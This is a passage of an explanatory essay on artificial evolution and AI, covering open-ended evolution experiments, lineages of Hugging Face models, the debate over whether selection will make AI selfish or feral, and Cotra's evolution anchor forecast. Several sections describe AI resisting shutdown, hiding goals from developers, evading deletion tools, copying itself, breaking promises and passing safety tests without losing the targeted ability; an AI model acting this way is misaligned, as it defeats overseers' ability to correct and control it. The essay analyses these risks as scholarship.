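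Coevolution could in principle supply new problems forever. Faster predators favor faster prey, which favor even faster predators. In most evolutionary algorithms, however, designers fix how the populations interact. These interactions were not fixed in Tierra, and its hosts and parasites did coevolve, but it still ran out of novelty. Coevolution alone is therefore not enough, at least in a world as small as Tierra's.

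The hardest difference to remove between artificial and natural evolution may be that artificial evolution doesn't produce new levels of individual. Biologists call the appearance of such a level a major transition. Single cells, for example, formed multicellular bodies in which they took on different jobs and could no longer reproduce on their own. Natural selection could then act on whole bodies. Miikkulainen and Forrest find nothing comparable in evolutionary computation, except where engineers built the levels themselves. In one project, researchers chose the levels of behavior that virtual creatures would evolve. They first evolved networks that made the creatures run, turn and strike, then used these as modules for evolving pursuit, evasion and attack, and finally used those as modules for evolving fight-or-flight behavior. Biologists cannot yet explain in detail how the natural transitions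 happened, so engineers don't have a known process to copy.

### Novelty search and POET

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the goal during the search. It scores candidates only by how much they differ from earlier ones, and researchers check afterwards whether any solved the problem. This helps when the usual score is misleading. Suppose robots are evolved to find their way through a maze and are scored by how close they get to the exit. Robots that enter a dead end beside the exit score well, so the population gathers there. Novelty search soon stops rewarding that dead end and favors robots that reach unfamiliar parts of the maze, including the long way round to the exit.

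Someone still has to decide what makes two behaviors different. If the measure is a robot's final position in a maze of 10,000 squares, there are at most 10,000 behaviors to discover. Once the search has found them all, it runs out of novelty, as would any other search of a fixed space.

POET (2019) creates new problems as it searches. It pairs each agent with an environment, such as an obstacle course for a simulated walker. It makes small changes to the environments, trains the agents and sometimes moves an agent from one environment to another. According to Hughes and colleagues, this produces agents that can handle extremely difficult courses on which direct training fails. An agent may learn a skill on one course that another course turns out to require.

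POET's courses change only within a format that people designed. If gap width, step height and ground roughness define a course, POET can combine them in many ways but will never produce a river or a competing agent. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its agents can cross every possible terrain.

### Coevolving language models and their tasks

Sakana AI's AC/DC, from April 2026, applies coevolution to language models (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*). It starts with at least three models fine-tuned from the same base model. To create a new model, the system calculates how the parameters of two parents differ from the base, adds a weighted mixture of those differences to the base, and applies random noise.

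Meanwhile, a larger language model rewrites the tasks. It can create a new variation or make a task harder or easier, depending on how often the current models succeed. The system rejects tasks that are too similar to old ones or that no model can solve. It also rejects models that write gibberish, and favors models that do well on different tasks from their stronger competitors.

Dai and colleagues measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Averaged over four model families, groups of eight evolved models covered 10.2 percentage points more than a single much larger model. But the group had eight attempts at each question, and the larger model had one. When they asked one small model each question eight times, the evolved group led it by 2.0 points. When the group had to settle on a single answer, it did about as well as the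 larger model.

When the tasks also evolved, groups of eight models performed 3.62% better than groups that evolved on a fixed set of tasks. Three expert reviewers judged 69% of a sample of the evolved tasks to be unlike those in standard benchmarks, compared with 10% of the tasks from the benchmarks themselves.

This is evidence that coevolution can broaden a group's abilities, but not that it can do so indefinitely. The model that writes the tasks never changes, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that merging mostly recombines what the original models already knew. They also say that finding out whether innovation continues at the same rate would require much longer runs.

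### Culture among language-model agents

*TerraLingua* (March 2026) describes a world in which language-model agents have no assigned task. Twenty agents start on a grid of 2,500 squares, where they have to find food and can reproduce. Each agent lives for at most 100 time steps, and offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits. The underlying language model stays the same, so lasting changes in knowledge have to come from "artifacts", short texts that agents leave on the grid for others to read and edit.

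Some artifacts recorded where to find food, and others set out plans for sharing it. Late in one run, agents wrote orders for everyone to report to a certain square, and manifestos calling for freedom followed. Researchers had another language model rate each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 and trace which earlier artifacts had influenced it. They ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps, or until the population died out:

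| Version | Average survival (steps) | Artifacts per agent | Highly novel artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% |
| Agents cannot see existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% |

When the prompt encouraged creativity, the agents wrote so much that they neglected food and reproduction, and their populations soon died out. Most artifacts in every version had a novelty score of zero.

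The researchers argue that novelty matters less than whether agents build on earlier work. In the standard version, the longest chain of artifacts, each influenced by the one before, averaged 175 links, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. This comparison is hard to interpret because the standard populations lasted four times as long, which gave them more time to build chains. Chains were much shorter when agents could not see existing artifacts, but this is nearly true by definition, since a chain requires agents to reuse what others have written.

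The novelty scores also compare an artifact only with earlier ones in the same run, so the first bulletin board counts as new even though the language model's training data included descriptions of bulletin boards. The agents may be reproducing human culture more than inventing their own. The texts cannot change the physical rules of the world, and even the longest run lasts only 30 times an agent's maximum lifespan. The experiment shows that shared records help such agents coordinate and build on earlier texts, but it gives little evidence that the agents would keep producing novelty.

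### Whether life itself is open-ended

One reply is that nobody has proved life to be open-ended either. Channon points out that diversity on Earth must have a limit, if only because the number of atoms is finite. Calling it unbounded means that life has not reached that limit yet.

The fossil evidence is also less secure than its place in the top class suggests. More rock survives from recent periods than ancient ones, so later families are more likely to appear in the record even if diversity stays constant. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also had no neutral shadow for the fossils and assumed that any family in the record had been well adapted.

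An increase in complexity may not be evidence of a drive toward it. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould observed that life began near the lowest possible complexity, so it had more room to become complex than to become simpler. The maximum complexity can then rise over time even if each lineage is as likely to become simpler as more complex, much like the highest lineage in the coin-toss example. Simple organisms have remained abundant throughout life's history.

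These points refute the claim that life will produce novelty forever, but life still differs from artificial systems. Life has explored new forms for roughly four billion years without a clear sign of saturation, which López-Díaz and colleagues call "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales. AdA began to level off within about a month. Life has had far more time and larger populations, so scale may explain some of the difference, but that explanation needs evidence too.

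### What a finite run can show

A run of any length can show that a system kept producing novelty up to a certain point, but it cannot rule out that the system stops later. Hughes and colleagues therefore attach a time horizon to the claim that a system is open-ended, so AdA counts as open-ended for about a month. López-Díaz and colleagues simulated networks of 100 on-off switches for a million steps. Such a network has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states, so if it follows fixed rules, it could enter a new state at every step of the simulation and still be partway through a repeating loop.

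A plateau is inconclusive for a similar reason. Anyone who had stopped the *E. coli* experiment after 30,000 generations would have missed the growth on citrate.

Bedau and colleagues call a quantity "unbounded" only if it keeps growing at least in proportion to time. By that standard, the power law for *E. coli* fitness would count as bounded because it grows more slowly than that, even though it has no ceiling.

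Researchers can learn more from a finite run if they use it to test a prediction, as they did when they fitted the *E. coli* curves to early data and checked them against later generations. They can also raise a system's limits, such as its memory or population size, and see whether its ceiling rises too. Channon recommends this test and asks researchers to state how far they have taken it. In Geb, the ceiling on agents' complexity did rise, but only with the logarithm of the limits, so each doubling added about the same small amount. By Channon's formula, a world with room for a trillion times as many agents would still produce none with more than 60 active genes, compared with about 20,000 in a nematode worm.

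## Selection among AI systems in use

The evolving worlds and programs described so far ran inside experiments that their designers could stop. Released AI models form a larger population that no single designer controls. Developers copy these models, fine-tune them (train them further for a particular use), merge them and eventually stop using them. Some researchers argue that selection among these models will make AI systems selfish, and others reply that people are breeding AI much as they bred dogs.

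### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the records of all 1.86 million models on the site to reconstruct family trees. A model's record can name the "parent" model its developer started from. The developer may have fine-tuned the parent, merged it with another model, attached a small set of extra parameters (an adapter), or stored its parameters less precisely to save memory (quantization).

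One family consists of a language model from IBM and its 146 descendants. The original has 18 children, but only two of them have children of their own. Some other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by treating each model's metadata as its DNA. This metadata is a short standardized record of facts such as the model's license, languages and task. They compared the terms in pairs of records, giving more weight to rare terms. They looked only at fine-tuned models, because merged models have several parents and the other kinds rarely have descendants. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs.

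Laufer and colleagues found that siblings in these families were more alike than parents and children, unlike in biological families. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has ten traits and each child changes two at random, each child shares eight traits with its parent, but two siblings share only about 6.4 on average. Siblings can be more alike when children change in the same way. If every child replaces the same two traits with the same alternatives, siblings share all ten traits with each other and eight with their parent.

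The changes did tend to go in particular directions:

| Trait | Usual direction of change | Size or regularity |
|---|---|---|
| License | From restrictive to permissive | 15% of children differ from their parent, and one ordering of licenses fits 84% of the changes |
| Task | From processing raw inputs toward generating text, then classification | 23% differ, and one ordering fits 95% of the changes |
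| Languages | From many languages to English only | English is by far the most common destination |
| Documentation | From long to short | A child's description is about half as long as its parent's |

Some license changes may violate the parent model's terms. The license for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include the same agreement, which restricts certain uses. When a Gemma descendant has a different license, it is most often one without those restrictions.

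Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drift", although biologists use that word for change due to chance. They suggest that the trends reflect environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. That may be true, but a consistent difference between parents and children belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Showing selection would require a different comparison, such as whether models with permissive licenses have more descendants than models with restrictive ones.

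A trait can also become common because a popular ancestor happened to have it. Biologists call it a founder effect when the few individuals that start a population determine much of its later makeup. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) applies this idea to models that work with both images and text, using the same model collection and 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models.

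Metadata is also a poor substitute for DNA because it describes a model without determining how the model works. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's behavior and leave its metadata the same. About 30% of the derived models had descriptions that mentioned automatic generation, so some of the similarity between siblings may come from developers using the same software to fill in the metadata.

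Even so, open models clearly vary, inherit features and leave unequal numbers of descendants. People do the copying, and a model succeeds when developers choose it over others. The dispute about selfish AI depends on which traits lead to more descendants, which the data do not show.

### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI systems and that the results will probably be bad for people. The argument has roughly six steps:

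1. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different purposes.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate what worked.
3. Some systems will spread more than others. Together with the first two steps, this satisfies Lewontin's conditions.
4. Selection favors whatever helps a system spread, including traits that harm people. For example, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.
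5. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken the safeguards against such traits. An AI that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it.
6. The mechanisms that make animals cooperate will not protect people. Animals often help relatives, who share their genes, or partners who can return the favor. AIs are not our relatives, and very advanced ones may have little to gain from us.

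Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

The first three steps are easy to accept, and the Hugging Face data support them for open models. The fourth needs more evidence, because a harmful trait can help a system spread in one way and hinder it in another. Suppose 1,000 companies buy an AI that is easy to remove and 70% keep it, leaving 700 users. If only 600 companies buy one that is hard to remove, it will have 540 users even if 90% keep it. With different numbers, the hard-to-remove system would have more users. Lewontin's conditions establish that selection occurs but do not determine which of these systems it favors.

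### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that selection occurs, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses the parents. Lewontin's conditions can be met whether or not people choose the parents, but human choice strongly affects which traits spread.

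People have bred many kinds of dog to be obedient and gentle, and they often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Aggression toward people therefore lowers a dog's fitness. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw.

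A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

They add two reasons to regard AI development as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Much of its inheritance is horizontal, because companies freely adopt each other's ideas, and engineers have enough foresight to make large changes on purpose.

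Horizontal inheritance offers little reassurance about safety, since it helps bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that an AI could similarly find and adopt code it needs to replicate. A process can therefore be less Darwinian and still harder to control. Foresight is more reassuring, as long as the people who have it also control what gets copied.

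Market competition might undermine that control, as Hendrycks predicts in the fifth step of his argument. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for customers. Passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous, and regulators set common standards. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of security failures exposed after the 1988 bombing of one of its planes over Lockerbie. Nuclear power also became safer.

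Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from nuclear power in two ways. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Engineers also understand far less about how an AI system works than about how a reactor does. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, though they also mention that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties. AI differs from aviation too, because airline passengers share the risk of a crash, while an AI system may harm people who never chose to use it.

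Another objection is that an intelligent system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real goals. Boudry and Friederich respond that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its selfishness would still need an explanation. This response defends their claim about natural selection, but training could produce the unwanted goal instead. They also set aside the argument from instrumental convergence, that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Neither danger requires evolution, so both would remain even if Hendrycks were wrong.

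Domestication may have involved less human control than the comparison assumes. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from more kinds of interaction than human control alone. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that most house cats still choose their own mates.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, success depends on an open environment, as it did in Tierra, and people gradually lose control.

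They expect the second scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception even among simple systems. This would not require AI smarter than people. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals' behavior without having a brain.

One of their central claims is that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Imagine a million copies of a self-replicating program, of which 100 can hide from a deletion tool. The tool removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of those that can hide, and the survivors then multiply until there are a million again. The share of copies that can hide grows quickly:

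| Uses of the deletion tool | Share of copies that can hide |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the survivors produce the next generation and that their offspring inherit the ability to hide. Both assumptions are reasonable for feral programs. They hold less well when a company withdraws a faulty model and builds the replacement from a different model, because the faulty model then leaves no descendants. But a weaker form of the problem remains if the company uses an imperfect safety test to choose among many candidates. Ofria's programs in Avida evolved to pass such a test without losing the ability it was supposed to remove.

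The other claim is that breeding for intelligence differs from breeding for milk. A cow that gives more milk is no better at getting out of its field, so farmers can increase the yield for centuries without losing control of the herd. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may also make a system better at deceiving people or finding weaknesses in its safeguards. They could therefore increase its ability to escape without selecting for it. This is a good reason to expect more capable systems to be harder to contain if they try to escape, but it doesn't show whether they will try.

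### The exchange with Boudry

Boudry replied to the paper at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). *PNAS* also published a letter from Boudry on the same theme. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered on July 2 in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

Boudry's main answer to the comparison with milk is that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability in one field need not bring a desire for power. But a chess program only chooses moves, while an AI agent may be able to write code, send messages and spend money. Müller and colleagues reply that usefulness and control can conflict, because an agent with more freedom to act is often more useful.

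They also doubt that breeders can test complex systems well enough, because tests show only what a system does and may miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. A billion uses would produce about 1,000 such failures. This problem affects any complex AI system, whether or not it evolved.

The two sides also disagree about whether selection by many independent parties counts as breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, so Müller and colleagues consider the market for these models closer to an ecosystem than to a farm. A developer may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for the ability to hold attention, and a criminal for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders. Medieval farmers also bred crops without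 central coordination, and their different aims produced different varieties. Different aims make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one direction, but a trait that serves many aims could still become common. Boudry accepts that bad actors may breed harmful systems and compares these actors to tobacco companies, which made cigarettes addictive on purpose.

Boudry argues that when language models deceive, they are mostly continuing the kind of story they are placed in, and that developers train them to stop behaving badly. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives a system influence over people, whatever causes the deception. Boudry's explanation also fits the o3 experiments poorly, because that model's willingness to break a promise changed during reinforcement learning.

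Boudry and Müller and colleagues disagree mainly about how close the danger of uncontrolled evolution is. Müller and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks that decide which of its agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues respond that AI agents have already copied themselves in tests. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say that it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. However, copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution.

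Boudry expects that even feral AI would lead to a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could help find and stop the others. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They argue that if some experts think society could collapse, governments should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This argument is about what to do under uncertainty and provides no evidence that the outcome is likely. It is most convincing for cheap measures, such as keeping records of which models descend from which.

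One dispute was partly a misunderstanding. Müller and colleagues had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI, and Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant that scientists had known before the pandemic how such viruses could reach people, and that governments could have regulated those routes more strictly.

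Both sides accept that breeding differs from uncontrolled evolution, even though both processes meet Lewontin's conditions. They also agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, that attempts to eradicate feral systems would select for resistant ones, and that regulators should keep AI systems from reproducing on their own. Boudry thinks systems that can do so should probably be illegal, but expects some to appear eventually.

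Agreement on the two scenarios is of limited use to regulators who cannot tell which one they are in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one version to the next
- whether anything modifies them
- whether some versions do better than others, for instance in tests or on the market
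- whether it has access to the outside world, such as web browsers or cloud computers

The first four properties are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth affects how much harm an evolving system could do. Rana and Singh want developers to record each system's ancestry and prevent systems from renting computers or deploying themselves without supervision. They do not say how much of each property would be too much, so regulators would have to set the thresholds.

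### Humans and AI as one individual

These arguments all treat AI systems as separate from their users. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that the two could instead combine in a major evolutionary transition, as single cells did when they formed bodies. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes one possible division of roles, in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information. The early signs it lists include people's growing dependence on AI and AI's influence on their choice of partners.

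Dependence is not enough to create a new individual in the evolutionary sense. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce as units and pass on their shared features. Rainey describes three routes:

1. AI systems influence human evolution but do not reproduce. The combination has no offspring, so this does not yet create a new individual.
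2. AI systems reproduce on their own and form lasting partnerships with humans, like two species that come to depend on each other.
3. Parents pass their AI systems on to their children, so that each child inherits a combination of human and AI.

The third route would not require any change to human DNA. According to Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), people would only need to copy the contents of parents' AI devices to their children's, provided that the devices and their users keep adapting to each other in ways that affect reproduction.

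If humans and AI evolved as a single unit, humans might not be in charge of it. Complex cells arose when one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position even though they created AI, because selection on the combined unit would not depend on which part came first.

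Rainey acknowledges that this is speculative. The third route would also be slow, since four human generations take about a century. An AI system that a child inherits would probably be out of date within a few years, and replacing it would weaken the inheritance that the route requires.

Selection could work faster in Rainey's example of businesses. Companies compete but do not usually reproduce. If an AI system contained a company's routines and knowledge, the owners could copy it to start new companies like the old one. Selection could then favor the combinations of business and AI that produce the most successful copies. Such companies might prefer to keep employees who follow the AI's decisions, so people could lose influence without any change in their genes.

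### Capabilities and behavior

Most of these arguments are about how AI systems will behave, on the assumption that the systems will become more capable. They include Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will be selfish and Boudry and Friederich's reply. Rainey and Hochberg's proposal is about who would control a combined individual. The Hugging Face study records which languages and tasks developers list for a model, but not how well the model performs.

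Hendrycks claims that AI could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. But the number of generations does not determine how much each one improves. And if testing each new version takes a day, a lineage can have at most 365 tested generations a year, however quickly a computer can copy the files.

Müller and colleagues make a more direct claim about capabilities. They expect evolution to help AI get past obstacles that current learning methods cannot easily overcome. They also say that AI can evolve faster than organisms because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. Both advantages are real, but neither depends on selection. An engineer gets both by adding a useful feature to the next version of a program. The free exchange of ideas that Boudry and Friederich describe doesn't depend on selection either, and it probably speeds up progress while making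 the process less Darwinian.

Uncontrolled selection could make AI systems less capable in most respects. It would favor the systems that spread best, and a small program is easier to copy and hide than a large one. Tierra's parasites, for example, had an advantage because they were short. Feral AI would become more intelligent only if greater intelligence helped it obtain computing power or avoid deletion enough to make up for the extra computing power a larger model needs.

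## Using the history of life to forecast AI

Some forecasts use natural selection as a precedent without assuming that AI systems evolve. One adds up the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons and treats the total as the amount needed to build human-level AI. Another starts from how quickly humans overtook other apes and predicts a similar leap in AI.

### A budget of 10⁴¹ operations

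Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The work was for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. One of the report's six estimates, the evolution anchor, relies on a simple argument. Blind selection produced human intelligence, so engineers who repeated all of the computation involved should be able to produce it too. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

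| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at any one time | 10²¹ | There are 10²⁰ to 10²² nematode worms |
| Operations per second in each nervous system | 10⁴ | The worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 connections between neurons |
| Seconds since the first neurons | 10¹⁶ | Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago |

The product is 10⁴¹ operations, each one arithmetic step, such as an addition. The typical animal in this estimate is a worm because worms have probably been abundant throughout the period. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, so seven billion people perform 7 × 10²⁴ per second, nearly as many as the worms' 10²⁵, but there were few or no humans for most of that time.

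Cotra regarded the evolution anchor as close to an upper bound, with a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. The anchor that requires the least computation starts from a single human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of 32. Engineers should also be able to search more efficiently than evolution did. Wild populations are as large as their food supply allows, which may be far more than an efficient search needs. Luck also affects which animals reproduce, whereas an engineer can test directly for the desired ability.

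An earlier calculation shows how uncertain the total is. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of animals. They estimated that all living insects have 10²⁴ neurons between them, and multiplied by ten to include other animals, giving 10²⁵ at any one time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so simulating them all for a billion years would take 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. With the most detailed models they consider, the total exceeds 10⁵¹. They expect shortcuts to reduce the total greatly, but say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

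### Whether Earth was lucky

The estimate counts only the computation evolution used on Earth. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, repeating that computation will usually fail, and the expected amount needed to succeed is a million times higher. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists an adjustment of up to this size among the criticisms it collects. The full adjustment would raise the total to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

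Intelligence evolved on Earth, but we can't infer from this how likely it was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, in which an outcome is certain to be observed because nobody would exist to observe the alternative.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose there are a million planets with life, and intelligence evolves on either 1,000 of them or one. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Under both hypotheses, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so people's existence favors neither. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favor hypotheses with more observers like them, which multiplies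 the odds of the 1,000-planet hypothesis over the one-planet hypothesis by 1,000.

The self-indication assumption therefore practically rules out the possibility that intelligence is extremely rare. But it also has consequences that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like them would have to become certain that they live in one. So Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence that does not depend on this assumption.

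One source of evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability. Observers must have intelligent ancestors however rarely intelligence evolves, so its appearance in other lineages is more informative than its appearance in ours. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants became intelligent separately from the human line too. This suggests that a simple nervous system can evolve into that of a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

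The evidence does not cover the earliest or latest steps toward human intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the origin of neurons could still have been a fluke. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented this by occupying the niche first. An octopus brain may also work in a way that cannot be extended to human abilities.

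The timing of intelligence on Earth is also hard to reconcile with hundreds of "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so intelligence appeared after roughly 80% of that period. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, then among the planets that complete them all in time, the share that finish in the first 80% of the period is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps, but about one in five billion for 100 steps.

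This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Imagine a burglar who has an hour to open several locks by guessing. If the burglar succeeds, the time spent on a lock that normally takes ten hours will be similar to the time spent on one that normally takes a million years. One step could therefore have been almost impossibly unlikely. How much that matters for AI depends on which step it was. Engineers don't need to repeat the origin of the cell, but they would face a much harder problem if the unlikely step was the evolution of the brain's design.

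### The cost of simulating an environment

Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which brains evolved. Animals had to find food and avoid predators, and a simulation would have to provide similar challenges. This could add significantly to the total because the brains in the estimate are so small. If simulating a worm's surroundings took a million operations per second, it would require 100 times as much computation as simulating its brain and raise the total to 10⁴³ operations. The same surroundings would add almost nothing to the computation needed for a human brain.

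Estimates of the computation required vary enormously. Ahuja and Schmidt cite one of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Ege Erdil divided the energy Earth has received from the Sun by the theoretical minimum energy for a computation and got 10⁴⁵. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that minimum with the efficiency of a human body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly less than Cotra's figure. Their result is a less certain upper limit than Erdil's because it assumes that the average natural process computes no more efficiently than a human body.

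Hardly anyone thinks an engineer would need to simulate every molecule. One reply in the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* is that AI could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. Artificial life experiments give some reason for doubt, since evolution in Tierra and other simple worlds soon stopped producing anything new. But those experiments used a tiny fraction of the computation in Cotra's budget, so they don't show what a simple world could produce with all of it.

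### An upper bound or an expected cost

Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. That limit is a million billion times less than the budget of 10⁴¹, and equals about ten seconds of evolution at Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ operations per second. Cotra made a similar comparison in 2020 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training equaled less than a second of evolution, so by this measure it should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

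The evolution anchor is therefore a very poor guide to how much computation engineers should expect to need. It works better as an upper bound, since succeeding with far less computation would not contradict it. Even the upper bound assumes that Earth was not unusually lucky and that an environment requiring little computation would be enough. Because the bound is so far above the amount of computation used today, it is also of little use for predicting when AI will reach a given ability. It is mainly useful as a reply to people who think that no feasible or imaginable amount of computation would be enough.

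Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their training starts with the products of human brains and thousands of years of culture. Nobody has shown how much computation AI would need without them. The fact that current models take relatively little computation to train therefore does not show that nearly all of evolution's computation was unnecessary.

Engineers also have foresight. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses standard results from population genetics to show how slow selection is without it. A single new mutation that gives its carriers a fraction s more children has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone in a population of N. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, the chance is about 6% and the spread takes about 768 generations.

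Adaptations with several parts take even longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, so B will probably disappear. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The programmer can make one part with a later part in mind, learn from a single failed test and post the finished code for others to use.

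The formulas can't be used to convert an amount of evolution into an equivalent amount of engineering, partly because many genes can spread through a sexual population at once. They also describe genes that have to spread through births, whereas a useful program can reach a million computers in a day. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* accepts that natural selection has been slow but argues that this overlooks how fast code can spread and the other ways new code can arise.

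AlphaEvolve's two matching edits for weight decay support Yudkowsky's point about foresight in code evolution. Foresight is limited in AI development, since engineers often cannot predict what a network will learn, but with gradient descent they do not have to wait for a useful mutation to arise by chance.

### How the forecast turned out

Cotra combined the six anchors in a weighted average, giving the evolution anchor 10% of the weight, and compared the result with the computation that companies could afford. The median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considers this about 20 years too late, mainly because of Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

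The forecast depended on "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared earlier assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency rose by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Cotra had relied largely on a study of how little computation newer image classifiers needed to match one from 2012. Matching the 2012 classifier was easy by then, and progress is faster on harder tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

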